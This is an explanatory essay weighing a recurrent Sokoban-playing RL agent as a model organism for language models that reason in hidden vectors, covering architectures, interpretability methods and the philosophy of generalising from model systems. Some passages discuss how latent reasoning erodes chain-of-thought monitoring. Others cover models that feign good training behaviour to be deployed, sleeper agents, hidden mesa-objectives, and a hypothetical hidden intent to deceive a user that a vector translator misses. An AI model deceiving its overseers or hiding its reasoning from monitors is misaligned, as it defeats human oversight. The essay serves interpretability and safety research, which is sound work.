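# Recurrent reinforcement-learning agents as model organisms for latent-reasoning language models

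## Recurrent game agents and language models that reason without words

A recurrent reinforcement-learning agent is a neural network that learns from reward which actions to take in an environment such as a game, and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step of computation to the next. A latent-reasoning language model, or latent reasoner, does its intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of written words. The best-studied agent has about 1.3 million parameters and can only push boxes around a grid, while the larger latent reasoners have billions and handle arithmetic, code and prose. But both do their intermediate work in numbers that nobody can read directly, and researchers have made substantial progress in interpreting the agent's. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how one such agent builds up a route in its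 hidden state, which they describe as the most detailed account so far of a network of that complexity.

That level of detail makes the agent a candidate model organism, a simple system that researchers study to learn about a harder one, as geneticists study fruit flies. The harder system is called the target system, and here it is a large latent reasoner. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, proposed the same agent as a model organism for learned planning. Using it to predict what happens inside language models requires separate evidence.

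### Recurrent policies

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns an agent's observations into probabilities over its possible actions. The simplest policy network is feedforward. It passes the current observation through a fixed stack of layers and outputs the probabilities, so the same observation always gives the same probabilities. A recurrent policy also takes in the hidden state from the previous step and outputs an updated one. It may give different probabilities when it sees the same observation again, because its hidden state has changed.

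Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in the hidden state. Training rewards actions, and the hidden state takes whatever form makes the rewarded actions more likely. In many games, an agent would need it to remember things that have gone off the screen. In a game like Sokoban, where the whole board is always in view and nothing happens by chance, the agent doesn't need that memory, so anything useful in the hidden state is more likely to be the product of computation, such as a partly worked-out route.

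### Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle played on a grid of walls, floor squares, boxes and targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box one square by stepping into it. The level ends when every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, which causes most of the difficulty.

A box in a corner cannot be pushed out because walls occupy the squares where the player would need to stand. If the corner is not a target, the level is lost, although the player can keep moving until time runs out. A box against a straight wall can slide along the wall but never come away from it. A box on a target can also block the only corridor to another target. A move that looks like progress may therefore make the level unsolvable twenty moves before the problem becomes visible.

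The game is PSPACE-complete for boards of unlimited size, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the puzzle. The levels in the agent studies are small enough to solve exactly. Taufeeque and colleagues used A*, a classical search algorithm, to find optimal solutions in a few seconds to 15 minutes per level, so they could compare the agent's behaviour with those solutions.

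Those levels come from Boxoban, a public collection of computer-generated puzzles in three grades of difficulty. Each puzzle has four boxes and four targets on a 10 by 10 grid, but the edge is always wall, so the playable area is 8 by 8. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, took the first grade, "unfiltered", straight from the generator. For the medium grade, they kept only levels that a small recurrent agent failed to solve in ten attempts, with its hidden state reset at every move so that it could not carry its working forward. The hard grade holds 3,332 levels that a stronger agent also failed to solve.

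### The Deep Repeating ConvLSTM

Guez and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in planner. Agents for such games had usually included a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and a search procedure, which tries out sequences of actions in that model. The Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC) is a general-purpose recurrent network that has neither component and learns from reward alone.

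Its building block is the ConvLSTM. An ordinary LSTM (long short-term memory) holds a list of numbers, the cell state $c$, and updates it through gates, which are learned multipliers:

$$c' = f \odot c + i \odot \tanh(u), \qquad h' = o \odot \tanh(c')$$

In these equations, $u$ is the proposed new content, the forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old state is kept, the input gate $i$ sets how much new content is added, and the output gate $o$ sets how much the unit passes on as its output $h'$. The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication. A ConvLSTM arranges these numbers in a grid that matches the game board and computes the gates with 3 by 3 convolutions, so the new state at a square depends on that square and its eight neighbours.

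The name DRC(3,3) means three ConvLSTM layers, run three times per move. Each run through the layers is a tick. If $e_t$ is the encoded picture of the board at move $t$ and $F$ stands for one pass through all three layers, the hidden state $s$ changes as

$$s_t = F(F(F(s_{t-1}, e_t), e_t), e_t)$$

Each layer has its own weights and reuses them at every tick, so the network repeats the same procedure before each move, for a total depth of nine layers. Every layer receives the board as input at every tick. The hidden state after the last tick becomes the starting state for the next move's computation.

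Each layer has 32 channels, with 32 cell-state numbers and 32 outputs for every square. The three layers together hold 192 numbers per square, or 19,200 for the board. The last layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick. A pooled summary of the whole board also goes to every square, because 3 by 3 convolutions alone would carry a signal only one square per layer. A small conventional network then converts the final state into probabilities for the four moves.

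The agent plays better when its hidden state is laid out as a grid. When Guez and colleagues replaced the ConvLSTMs with ordinary LSTMs, whose hidden state is a flat list of numbers, the share of unfiltered test levels solved after a billion steps fell from 99 to 74 percent. No language model has a hidden state that matches its subject matter square by square.

Most of the interpretability work concerns a replication by Taufeeque and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI. Their DRC(3,3) has 1,285,125 parameters. The original paper lists 2,042,376, but its authors confirmed to the replicators that the two architectures are comparable in size and that some of the published counts were typographical errors. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) on 8 by 8 boards in symbolic form for 250 million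 steps, about an eighth as long as the FAR.AI network. Findings shared by the two groups therefore come from two separately trained networks.

Both groups used actor-critic training. The network has two outputs, a policy $\pi$ (the actor) and an estimate $v$ of the reward still to come (the critic). After the agent takes action $a_t$ and collects a return $g_t$, training shifts the weights in the direction

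$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t)$$

so an action becomes more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The FAR.AI agent played 2.003 billion steps under IMPALA, a method in which many copies of the agent play at once and one learner updates the weights.

The agent receives −0.1 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. Guez and colleagues list a step penalty of −0.01. Solving a level in 30 steps earns −3 + 4 + 10 = 11 points if no box leaves its target once placed, while an agent that places no boxes in the 120 steps allowed at evaluation scores −12. The step penalty favors shorter solutions, but no part of the reward is defined in terms of plans or the hidden state.

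The replicated agent solved 99.3 percent of unfiltered test levels and 76.6 percent of medium validation levels. Guez and colleagues interpreted such scores, and the agent's improvement when given extra computing time, as signs of planning.

### Continuous-thought models

A standard language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its layers turn the text so far into a final hidden vector $h$, and an output matrix $W$ turns $h$ into probabilities over the vocabulary. The model then picks a token, which becomes the next input. In chain of thought, the model uses this loop to reason by writing out its intermediate steps, so each step is part of the input for the next.

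*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that lets a language model reason without producing words. The model skips the output matrix and feeds $h$ itself back in as the next input. Each vector fed back this way is called a continuous thought. Special markers open and close the latent reasoning, and the model then returns to ordinary text to give its answer.

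Coconut first trains the model on problems with full written chains of thought. Stage $k$ then replaces the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ continuous thoughts, where $c$ is a fixed number of thoughts per step. The loss is computed only on the remaining text, so the thoughts are trained to help predict what comes after them, not to reproduce the steps they replaced. For a logic task with solutions of at most six steps, the curriculum had six stages, and the base model was GPT-2, which is small by present standards.

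Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, objected that errors build up over such a staged curriculum, and trained in a single stage. One model plays two parts. As teacher it learns to write out the reasoning. As student it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A third loss term ties the two together at one point, the colon in "The answer is:", where it penalises the distance between the student's activations and the teacher's at each of the $M$ layers:

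$$\mathcal{L}_{KD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}} \right|$$

The gradient flows only to the student. The teacher's state just before the answer should already hold the result of the written steps, so a student that matches it has to reach the same result without writing. Shen and colleagues also removed the last written step from the teacher's text, because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it. On GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-2 scored 43.7 percent with CODI, 44.1 percent with written reasoning and 19.1 percent with none. For Llama 3.2 1B the figures were 55.6, 61.6 and 30.9, so CODI fell further short of written reasoning on the larger model.

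Both methods depend on gold reasoning traces, which are known correct sequences of intermediate steps. The Sokoban agent had no such traces and learned its own way of working from reward, whereas a continuous-thought model learns to do without text that people or other models wrote for it. Research models in this family are also still small. The largest model tested in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a causal study of both methods, was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about four billion parameters.

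### Recurrent-depth models

The other family keeps the ordinary token loop and adds a loop inside it. A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the model that later work most often takes apart, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers, the prelude $P$, turn the input text $x$ into vectors $e$. A core block $R$ of four layers then updates a hidden state $s$ over $r$ loops, and two last layers, the coda $C$, turn the result into next-token probabilities $p$:

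$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The starting state $s_0$ is random noise. The model has eight distinct layers, but at 32 loops its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

Huginn closely resembles the DRC. Both apply the same weights repeatedly and feed the input back in on every pass. Geiping and colleagues argue that this keeps the process stable, because if the input arrived only at the start, the result would depend on the initial state. The DRC carries its hidden state from one move to the next, whereas the basic Huginn design is recurrent only in depth. It starts the loop at each token position from fresh noise and gets information from earlier positions through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on preceding text.

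Huginn was trained with ordinary next-token prediction on 800 billion tokens, with a heavy share of code and mathematics but no special reasoning demonstrations. The number of loops varied randomly around a mean of 32 so that the model would work at many depths, and gradients were backpropagated through only the last eight loops to save memory. The loop is not trained to match gold reasoning traces, and in that respect this family of models is more like the agent than Coconut is. Unlike the agent, however, these models learn from text rather than from the consequences of their actions.

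Later models scaled the idea up. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, in sizes of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The Ouro models were trained with four loops on 7.7 trillion tokens, under an objective that also teaches them how many loops to use. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) applied looping to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token; its larger model has 20 billion parameters. *Closing the Loop* (2026) converts an existing pretrained model into a looped one by adding a single learned number that controls how the input mixes into each pass, and by modifying the loss. If such conversions hold up at larger sizes, a developer could add latent reasoning to a model trained without it.

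### What readable reasoning is good for

When a model writes down its reasoning, a person or a second model can check this chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test or mislead a user, and step in before the model acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of oversight is imperfect but worth preserving, and that it is fragile because changes in training or architecture, including latent reasoning, could take it away.

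Their argument rests partly on how transformers work. A standard model runs a fixed number of layers per token, so any longer chain of computation has to pass through the tokens. On a hard enough problem, at least some of the working must therefore appear in the text. That text may be inaccurate, since Hao and colleagues note that earlier studies found models reaching answers by a different route from the one they wrote down. Even so, a monitor can read the text that long reasoning has to pass through.

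Latent reasoning widens or removes that bottleneck. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so one written token can convey at most 16 bits, while the hidden state behind it holds 5,280 numbers and may have gone through more than a hundred layers of computation since the last token. A continuous-thought model can do all its reasoning without writing a word. Early evidence suggests that models write less as their latent computation grows. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) reports that Koi-4B, a looped model of about four billion parameters, wrote 32.7 percent fewer tokens at four loops than at one, and scored higher. The paper interprets the drop as latent depth taking over some of the written reasoning. That may be right, but a more capable model might also make fewer detours, and a token count cannot separate the two explanations.

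An overseer who loses the text has to fall back on the hidden vectors, and reading those takes instruments that can themselves be wrong.

### Tools for reading and testing hidden states

Four methods recur in the experiments on both kinds of system.

- A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a named feature, such as the direction in which a box will next move, from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.
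- *Vocabulary projection*, or the logit lens, turns a hidden vector into a ranking of words with the model's own output matrix. It works on a continuous thought too, even though nothing in Coconut's training requires the thought to correspond to a word.
- A *causal intervention* changes activations or weights and measures whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. If some number in the hidden state really means "push this box left", then raising it should send the box left.
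- *Activation patching* is a causal intervention that copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the answer shifts towards the one that belongs to the first input, the copied activations carried something that the model was using.

The agent is easier to probe because a researcher can get labels by letting it play on and recording where the boxes go. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a gold reasoning trace, but the model may not have solved the problem the way the trace shows. Vocabulary projection has no real counterpart in the agent, whose only outputs are four moves and a value estimate. It may work on language models because of a natural-language prior, the tendency of a model trained on text to keep its internal vectors close to the representations of words. A network trained only on Sokoban has no such tendency.

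### The question in testable form

Asking whether the agent "resembles" a latent reasoner leads nowhere much, since any two networks are alike in some ways and unlike in others. A sharper version fixes an experiment and an outcome. Let $A$ be the event that the experiment gives that outcome on the agent, and $L$ the event that its counterpart gives the same outcome on a latent reasoner. By Bayes' rule,

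$$\frac{P(L \mid A)}{P(\neg L \mid A)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(\neg L)} \times \frac{P(A \mid L)}{P(A \mid \neg L)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly a result on the agent supports expecting the same of the language model. If it is well above 1, the result is a reason to expect the same. If it is close to 1, the agent was about as likely to give that result whether or not it holds for the language model, so the experiment is informative only about Sokoban. If it is below 1, the result is evidence against the same being true of the language model.

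Nobody can compute the fraction exactly, but pairs of experiments with the same design, one on the agent and one on the language model, provide evidence about it. Giving the agent extra thinking steps, in which it receives the same observation again and its chosen action is not carried out, can be paired with giving the language model extra loops or extra continuous thoughts. Probing the agent for future box moves can be compared with probing the language model for later reasoning steps. Each pair tests whether a result on the agent raises or lowers the probability of the same result on a latent reasoner.

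## The case for and against learning about large systems from small ones

Before running any pair of experiments, a researcher needs some reason to expect that a result on the agent will be relevant to the language model. Biologists face the same problem when they draw conclusions about people from experiments on flies, and they and philosophers of biology have worked out what can justify such conclusions.

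### Ancestry and convenience

Biologists usually justify generalizing from model organisms by appealing to evolution. Ankeny and Leonelli (2020) explain in *Model Organisms* that all living things descend from common ancestors and therefore share some of their genes and development. This lets a biologist treat a mouse as a sample of a wider class of animals. But shared ancestry supports only a presumption that findings carry over, and each particular claim still needs its own evidence.

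Convenience also has a lot to do with which species become models. Ankeny and Leonelli give the example of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a plant of no agricultural value. Its supporters promoted it in the 1960s as a botanical counterpart to the fruit fly, but it resisted the chemicals used to cause mutations, and many geneticists turned to tomato and maize instead. In 1986 a new technique, which used a bacterium to carry genes into the plant, made mutants easy to produce, though the plant was no more similar to crops like wheat than before. By 2000 it had become the first plant with a fully sequenced genome.

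Some model organisms show the condition of interest only when someone induces it. Mice offered both alcohol and water mostly choose water, which makes them seem poor models of alcoholism, so researchers agreed on conditions for a valid experiment. The animal has to drink enough alcohol to be affected by it, drink it for the drug's effect rather than the taste or calories, and be willing to work for it. A critic can then dispute one of those conditions without rejecting the whole comparison.

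Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish a model's representational scope, the range of systems it stands for, from its representational target, the phenomenon it is meant to represent in them. For the Sokoban agent, the scope would have to be some class of networks that includes large latent reasoners, and the target might be how a hidden state stores unfinished work. Nobody has established which networks belong to that class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about using neural networks as stand-ins for animals and people. Because the networks share no evolutionary history with animals or people, it is unclear which systems the results should cover.

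Two neural networks have no common ancestor, but they are both trained by gradient descent, and the DRC and Huginn also both apply the same weights repeatedly. Whether these similarities help justify generalizing from one network to the other, as common ancestry does for species, depends on whether networks trained separately tend to arrive at similar solutions.

The agent could play a more modest role, as a Krogh organism. The physiologist August Krogh observed that many problems are easiest to study in a particular animal, and *‘Extreme’ Organisms and the Problem of Generalization* calls such animals Krogh organisms. The standard example is the squid, whose giant nerve fibre is large enough to make electrical measurements practical. Biologists usually don't generalise from Krogh organisms as they do from mice. The Sokoban agent fits this description rather well because its hidden state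 is laid out like the board, which makes one mechanism unusually easy to see. That layout is no evidence that other networks have the same mechanism.

### The extrapolator's circle

In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the central difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Studying a model is worthwhile only if there are limits on what we can learn from the target directly. But to show that the model is suitable, we seem to need to know how the target works, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the model.

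One way around the extrapolator's circle is to assume that results carry over unless there is a known reason they should not. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that someone who knows little about either system will also know of few differences between them, so under this rule ignorance makes extrapolation easier to justify.

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing, in which the researcher works out the mechanism in the model, identifies the stages at which the target is most likely to differ, and compares the two systems at those stages. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, which causes cancer in rats but had no such effect in mice. Population studies linked it to cancer in people, but researchers could not ethically test that link by experiment, so they had to determine whether rats or mice were the better model for humans.

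Mice, rats and humans begin to break aflatoxin down in a similar way. In the next phase, mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The resulting compound binds to DNA in the livers of living rats and leads to a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore the better model, and researchers could say so without following the whole process in humans. Trott cautions that the comparison was between living rats and human cells in a dish, so some of the difference in the amount of DNA damage might come from the laboratory conditions.

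Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, objects that Steel's method can justify the conclusion that a cause has the same kind of effect in the target, but several different mechanisms could produce that effect. This matters more for neural networks than in toxicology, where the effect may be all anyone needs to know, because interpretability tries to explain the mechanism. If extra computation improves both the agent and a language model, that doesn't show that both use the time to improve a plan.

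Still, this circularity is less of a problem here than in toxicology. No ethical rule prevents researchers from altering a latent reasoner's activations, and they can experiment on models with a few billion parameters. The problem is most serious for the largest commercial models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. For those, the best available procedure is Steel's, which is to find out what happens in the agent, test the doubtful stages in a smaller latent reasoner, and extrapolate only as far as the two agree.

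### Building the failure in order to study it

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic brought the term "model organism" into AI safety in 2023 with *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They proposed deliberately creating examples of the failures that might one day make AI systems an existential threat, because there was hardly any strong evidence about the most worrying ones. In one such failure, a model performs well in training so that its developers will deploy it, and then pursues some other aim.

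In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares this work to mouse studies, in which researchers produce a disease in the laboratory and then try to understand it. One use he describes is testing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If the same argument would also lead to the conclusion that a model deliberately made unsafe is safe, the argument is flawed.

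One reader of *Model Organisms of Misalignment* doubted that early model organisms provide strong evidence of what will happen in practice, but still thought them a good place to start. Another called the approach very fruitful and credited it with leading to papers such as *Sleeper Agents*. These judgments are compatible, because a single constructed example can show that a failure is possible, or that a detection method misses it, but neither result shows how often the failure will arise when nobody is trying to produce it.

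The objection that experimenters created the phenomenon themselves applies to these models but not to the Sokoban agent, because nobody trained the agent to have a plan in its hidden state. However, the agent is much less like a latent-reasoning language model than a language model with an induced fault would be.

Taufeeque and colleagues connect their work to the same concerns through mesa-optimisers, AI systems that have learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning. Such a system's goals may differ from the ones its developers trained it on. Knowing how a network represents plans and objectives might help someone notice the difference. Studying the agent can help researchers understand how plans are represented, but they can learn much less from it about hidden objectives, since everything it does in Sokoban is consistent with trying to solve the level.

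### Do separately trained networks find the same solution?

For neural networks, the closest equivalent to an argument from ancestry is the universality hypothesis, which holds that different models learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. In 2020, Olah and colleagues found evidence for the hypothesis in image models. The early layers of many networks had detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, and the circuits behind these detectors were analogous across networks.

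Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested the universality hypothesis on a problem for which they could work out the network's whole algorithm. They trained small networks to take two elements $a$ and $b$ of a mathematical group and output their product $ab$. Examples include adding hours on a clock face and applying two reorderings of five objects in sequence.

The networks solved this by turning each element into a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. They then gave every possible answer $c$ the score

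$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. This score is highest when $c = ab$. For a clock with $n$ hours, the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes

$$2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

for some whole number $k$. It peaks at the right answer, $c = a+b$, for any choice of $k$, so the task itself gives a network little reason to prefer one value over another.

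Chughtai and colleagues most closely analysed a network that had learned the 120 reorderings of five objects. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in its output scores, and keeping only that part reduced its test loss by 70 percent. This is strong evidence that the researchers had found the network's algorithm. Other networks, with different architectures and trained on different groups, used the same general method. But which families they learned, how many, and in what order varied, even between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

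Chughtai and colleagues reject strong universality, the claim that similarly trained models all contain the same circuits. They accept a weak form, in which common principles underlie circuits that differ in detail between networks. They add that if universality fails, researchers should spend less time analyzing toy models by hand and more on automated methods that work directly on the models they care about.

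Neither form of the universality hypothesis justifies generalising from Sokoban networks to language models, because the hypothesis is about similar tasks, and pushing boxes is not similar to predicting text. Even if strong universality were true, it would only justify generalising from one Sokoban network to another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field lacks a coherent theory of when a claim about one language model's mechanisms should hold for another, and a game agent differs from a language model more than two language models differ from each other.

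Some kinds of claim are more likely than others to transfer from the small agent to a language model. The agent's circuits for extending a path to the right are tied to a grid and almost certainly won't transfer. A broader pattern, such as building a solution from both ends and abandoning the parts that turn out not to work, might transfer if the language model faces a problem with that structure. A claim about a method, for example that linear probes can find intermediate results in a recurrent state, requires the least similarity between the two networks. Both must store information in a form that the probe can read, but they can store different information and use it differently.

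### What a small agent offers

The agent's greatest practical advantage is its supply of labels. For every square, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded which direction the agent moved when it next left the square, or noted that it never returned, and did the same for the boxes. A computer can calculate these labels exactly, and each board provides a hundred of them. Unlike gold reasoning traces, they record what the network itself later did.

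Labels that record an agent's behaviour exactly can still misrepresent its plan at a given step, because the plan can change. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues show, the probe at first predicts a route for the fourth box that the agent later abandons. That prediction counts as a mistake, though it may have matched the agent's plan at the time. Taufeeque and colleagues also left out the first five steps of every game, when the plan was still forming.

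Interventions on the agent are easy to evaluate because a computer can check whether the box moved in the intended direction. Taufeeque and colleagues used 10,000 moves to test their labels for the agent's channels. A computer can also check whether an intervention changed a language model's answer to an arithmetic question as intended. Essays are much harder to check because someone has to decide what a successful change would look like.

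The agent is also small enough to retrain under different conditions. For example, the FAR.AI group reduced the penalty for waiting to test whether the agent had learned to pause to gain computing time. Retraining Huginn or Ouro to test one such idea would mean processing hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

Retraining lets researchers study several networks at once. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out the planning mechanism in one DRC(3,3) and found the main results again in four others trained from different random starting points. Chughtai's findings about variation between networks make this check important. The group also reports a causal plan representation in a ResNet, a feedforward network with no hidden state to carry forward. This supports the idea that Sokoban networks tend to represent plans, but it also means that recurrence cannot fully explain why they do.

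FAR.AI has published its models and code, so others can repeat the experiments or try a new method on the same network. This mattered more when no latent reasoners had public weights.

### Four objections

The agent only plays Sokoban, so everything that matters in its hidden state relates to boxes, walls and routes. A language model may use the same vector for grammar, arithmetic and the tone of its answer, which gives a probe more ways to go wrong. In defence of the narrow task, researchers know the right answer and can repeat the work on other games with little extra work. This is a good argument for starting with Sokoban, but it becomes less persuasive the longer the evidence comes from Sokoban alone.

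Scale is a more obvious objection, since Huginn has some 2,700 times as many parameters as the agent. How much scale matters depends on the method. A linear probe or an activation patch works in much the same way on a larger network, though it may need more data. But Taufeeque and colleagues also inspected all 96 channels of their agent by hand, finding no clear meaning for 21 of them, and a larger model would have far too many channels for anyone to inspect. Their simpler automatic labelling, which they used to check the four other networks, is more likely to be useful at scale.

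The agent has no language, which makes it a useful control for some purposes, because anything found in its hidden state must have developed without a natural-language prior. But it also has nobody to mislead. The essay *Reflections on Neuralese* shows why that matters, using earlier work on two small networks that learned to communicate in vectors. One network saw which of two bird pictures had a star and had to tell the other network. Researchers translated the messages by training a classifier to recover the situation that produced them, in this case which bird had the star.

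That works well enough when both sides are cooperating. But suppose a user asks a language model for secure code. A translator of this kind would give the same translation to a vector that means "I will do this properly" and one that means "I will deceive the user", because both arose from the same request. The method could pass every test on the bird game and still miss the distinction an overseer needs, and a monitor tested only on Sokoban could fail in the same way.

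Finally, the agent has had no pretraining, whereas Coconut and CODI start from language models already trained on large amounts of text. Their vectors may still reflect patterns learned from that text. However, a developer might train a future latent reasoner mainly by rewarding correct answers, with no written steps to imitate. That system would be like the agent, and unlike Coconut, in at least this respect. The way to find out how much each difference matters is to test networks that have some of these features but not others.

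### How much one result should change a forecast

Suppose the agent is the easier case, and a researcher thinks a new method for reading hidden states has a 30 percent chance of working on large latent reasoners. If it works on them, it has a 95 percent chance of working on the agent too. If it doesn't, it still has a 70 percent chance of working on the agent, because small networks are easier to interpret. These figures are illustrative and don't come from data.

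Imagine 1,000 such methods. Of the 300 that work on the language model, 285 succeed on the agent and 15 fail. Of the 700 that don't, 490 succeed and 210 fail. A method that succeeds on the agent is therefore one of 775, of which 285 are good:

$$P(L \mid A) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.285}{0.775} \approx 0.37$$

A method that fails is one of 225, of which only 15 are good:

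$$P(L \mid \neg A) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.70 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.015}{0.225} \approx 0.07$$

Success raises the researcher's estimate from 30 to 37 percent (multiplying the odds by 1.36), while failure lowers it to 7 percent (dividing the odds by 6). Published interpretability results are mostly successes, so on these assumptions most of what we read about the agent should change our expectations only a little.

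Repeating the experiment on more agents helps rule out a fluke in one of them, but it adds hardly any evidence about language models. The five agents share a game, an architecture and a training method, and those are the things that might stop the result from transferring. Five successes are therefore not five independent pieces of evidence, which would have raised the estimate to 66 percent.

The large effect of failure depends on the assumption behind the 95 percent figure, that nearly anything that works on the language model would also work on the agent. Other assumptions give quite different results. Every row of this table starts from an estimate of 30 percent, and the numbers are again only illustrative.

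| Relation between agent and language model | Chance of success on agent if method works on language model | Chance of success on agent if it does not | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent is much easier | 95% | 70% | 37% | 7% |
| Agent is easier but a more selective test | 95% | 30% | 58% | 3% |
| Agent is harder | 50% | 25% | 46% | 22% |
| Method has no real counterpart on the agent | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |

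Success on the agent is more informative than failure when the agent is a harder case for the method than the language model is. If the method relies on something the agent lacks, neither result should change our expectations of how it will work on the language model.

The agent looks easier to study with probes and targeted edits, because its hidden state is aligned with the board, so a researcher who wants to know what will happen to a box knows which part of the state to examine. Vocabulary projection is easier to use on the language model, where it needs no labels or extra training. Its failure on a Sokoban network would not be evidence against using it on Coconut.

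*Reflections on Neuralese* warns against relying too much on projection, since an overseer who reads only the words will miss whatever else the vector carries. But Huginn's full list of vocabulary scores could preserve most of what is in its hidden vector. Most of the information is lost later, when the model picks one token or a person looks only at the few words at the top of the list. Language models are therefore easier to read than recurrent agents in one way and harder in others, so the two have to be compared separately for each method.

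A failure in a small system also counts against a method only if the method was at fault. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to train a probe to find the value that the agent gives to each plan, without success. They took this as weak evidence that the agent does not compare plans by value. If that is right, there was no such value to find, so the failure is no reason to expect less of probes elsewhere.

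### Studying small latent reasoners instead

Since about 2025, researchers have also had language models that reason in vectors and are small enough to study outside a large company, such as Huginn, Ouro and models trained with CODI. These models learn from text, so two of the four objections to the agent, its lack of language and its lack of pretraining, don't apply to them. The objection about scale is weaker, although a model with 3.5 billion parameters may still differ from one many times larger.

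A small latent reasoner is usually a better test than the Sokoban agent of whether a method will work on a large latent reasoner. If it rules out more of the methods that will fail, as the second row of the table assumes, a success on it raises the estimated chance that the method will work on the large model to 58 percent rather than 37. A further success on the Sokoban agent then adds little.

The agent is also not a very effective filter to apply beforehand. In the example with 1,000 methods, it removes 210 of the 700 bad ones, but also 15 good ones. That is worthwhile if the test takes an afternoon and the next one takes a month, but it would not justify years of work on Sokoban.

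Researchers can still use the agent to check interpretability methods. Taufeeque and colleagues first used probes to find its plan, and later found the channels that hold the plan by examining the network directly, which showed that the probes had been combining information from those channels. A researcher with a new method can try it on the same network and compare the result with an account based on weights and interventions as well as probes. Published work on latent reasoners does not yet seem to offer an equally detailed account, so when a probe and a vocabulary projection give conflicting readings of one of Huginn's vectors, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

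The agent is also one of the few well-understood networks that learned to plan from reward alone, which may matter if developers begin to train latent reasoners that way. For most other questions about latent reasoning in language models, I expect researchers to learn more in an hour from a small latent reasoner than from the Sokoban agent.

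## Experiments that change how long a system computes

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on what the system does. To test whether hidden computation matters, a researcher can vary how much of it a trained system does before answering, while keeping the problem and the weights fixed. If the results improve with more computation or worsen with less, the computation contributes to the answer. If nothing changes, whatever a probe finds in the hidden state may have no bearing on the answer.

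### Extra thinking steps in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues ran this test on the original DRC. They looked for behaviour that a planner should show, including better play when it has more time, rather than defining planning by what happens inside a network. They forced the agent to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board stayed the same, so the network received no new information, only more passes through its layers. Across five networks, performance on medium levels improved by about 5 percent. An agent built on an ordinary LSTM gained nothing, so a recurrent state is not enough by itself, and the network must also have learned a procedure that it can usefully continue.

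In the FAR.AI replication, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 points, with a slight drop beyond 16 steps. Their 2025 paper links the same 4.7-point gain to feeding the agent the first observation ten times. Guez and colleagues tested up to ten steps in the original experiment, but gave the gain only as "about 5%". The 2025 paper seems to have combined the original's ten steps with the replication's result for six.

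Testing on medium levels makes the gain from extra computing time look more typical than it is. Guez and colleagues selected those levels because a small DRC with no memory between moves failed to solve them, though it solved about 95 percent of the easy levels. The replicated agent already solves 99.3 percent of unfiltered levels, so extra time could add at most 0.7 percentage points.

Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding a bad early push. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed with none. Without the extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one such level, it blocked the second box's route while pushing the first into place. With six thinking steps, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for both. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions,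 but A* search did not need correspondingly more work to solve them.

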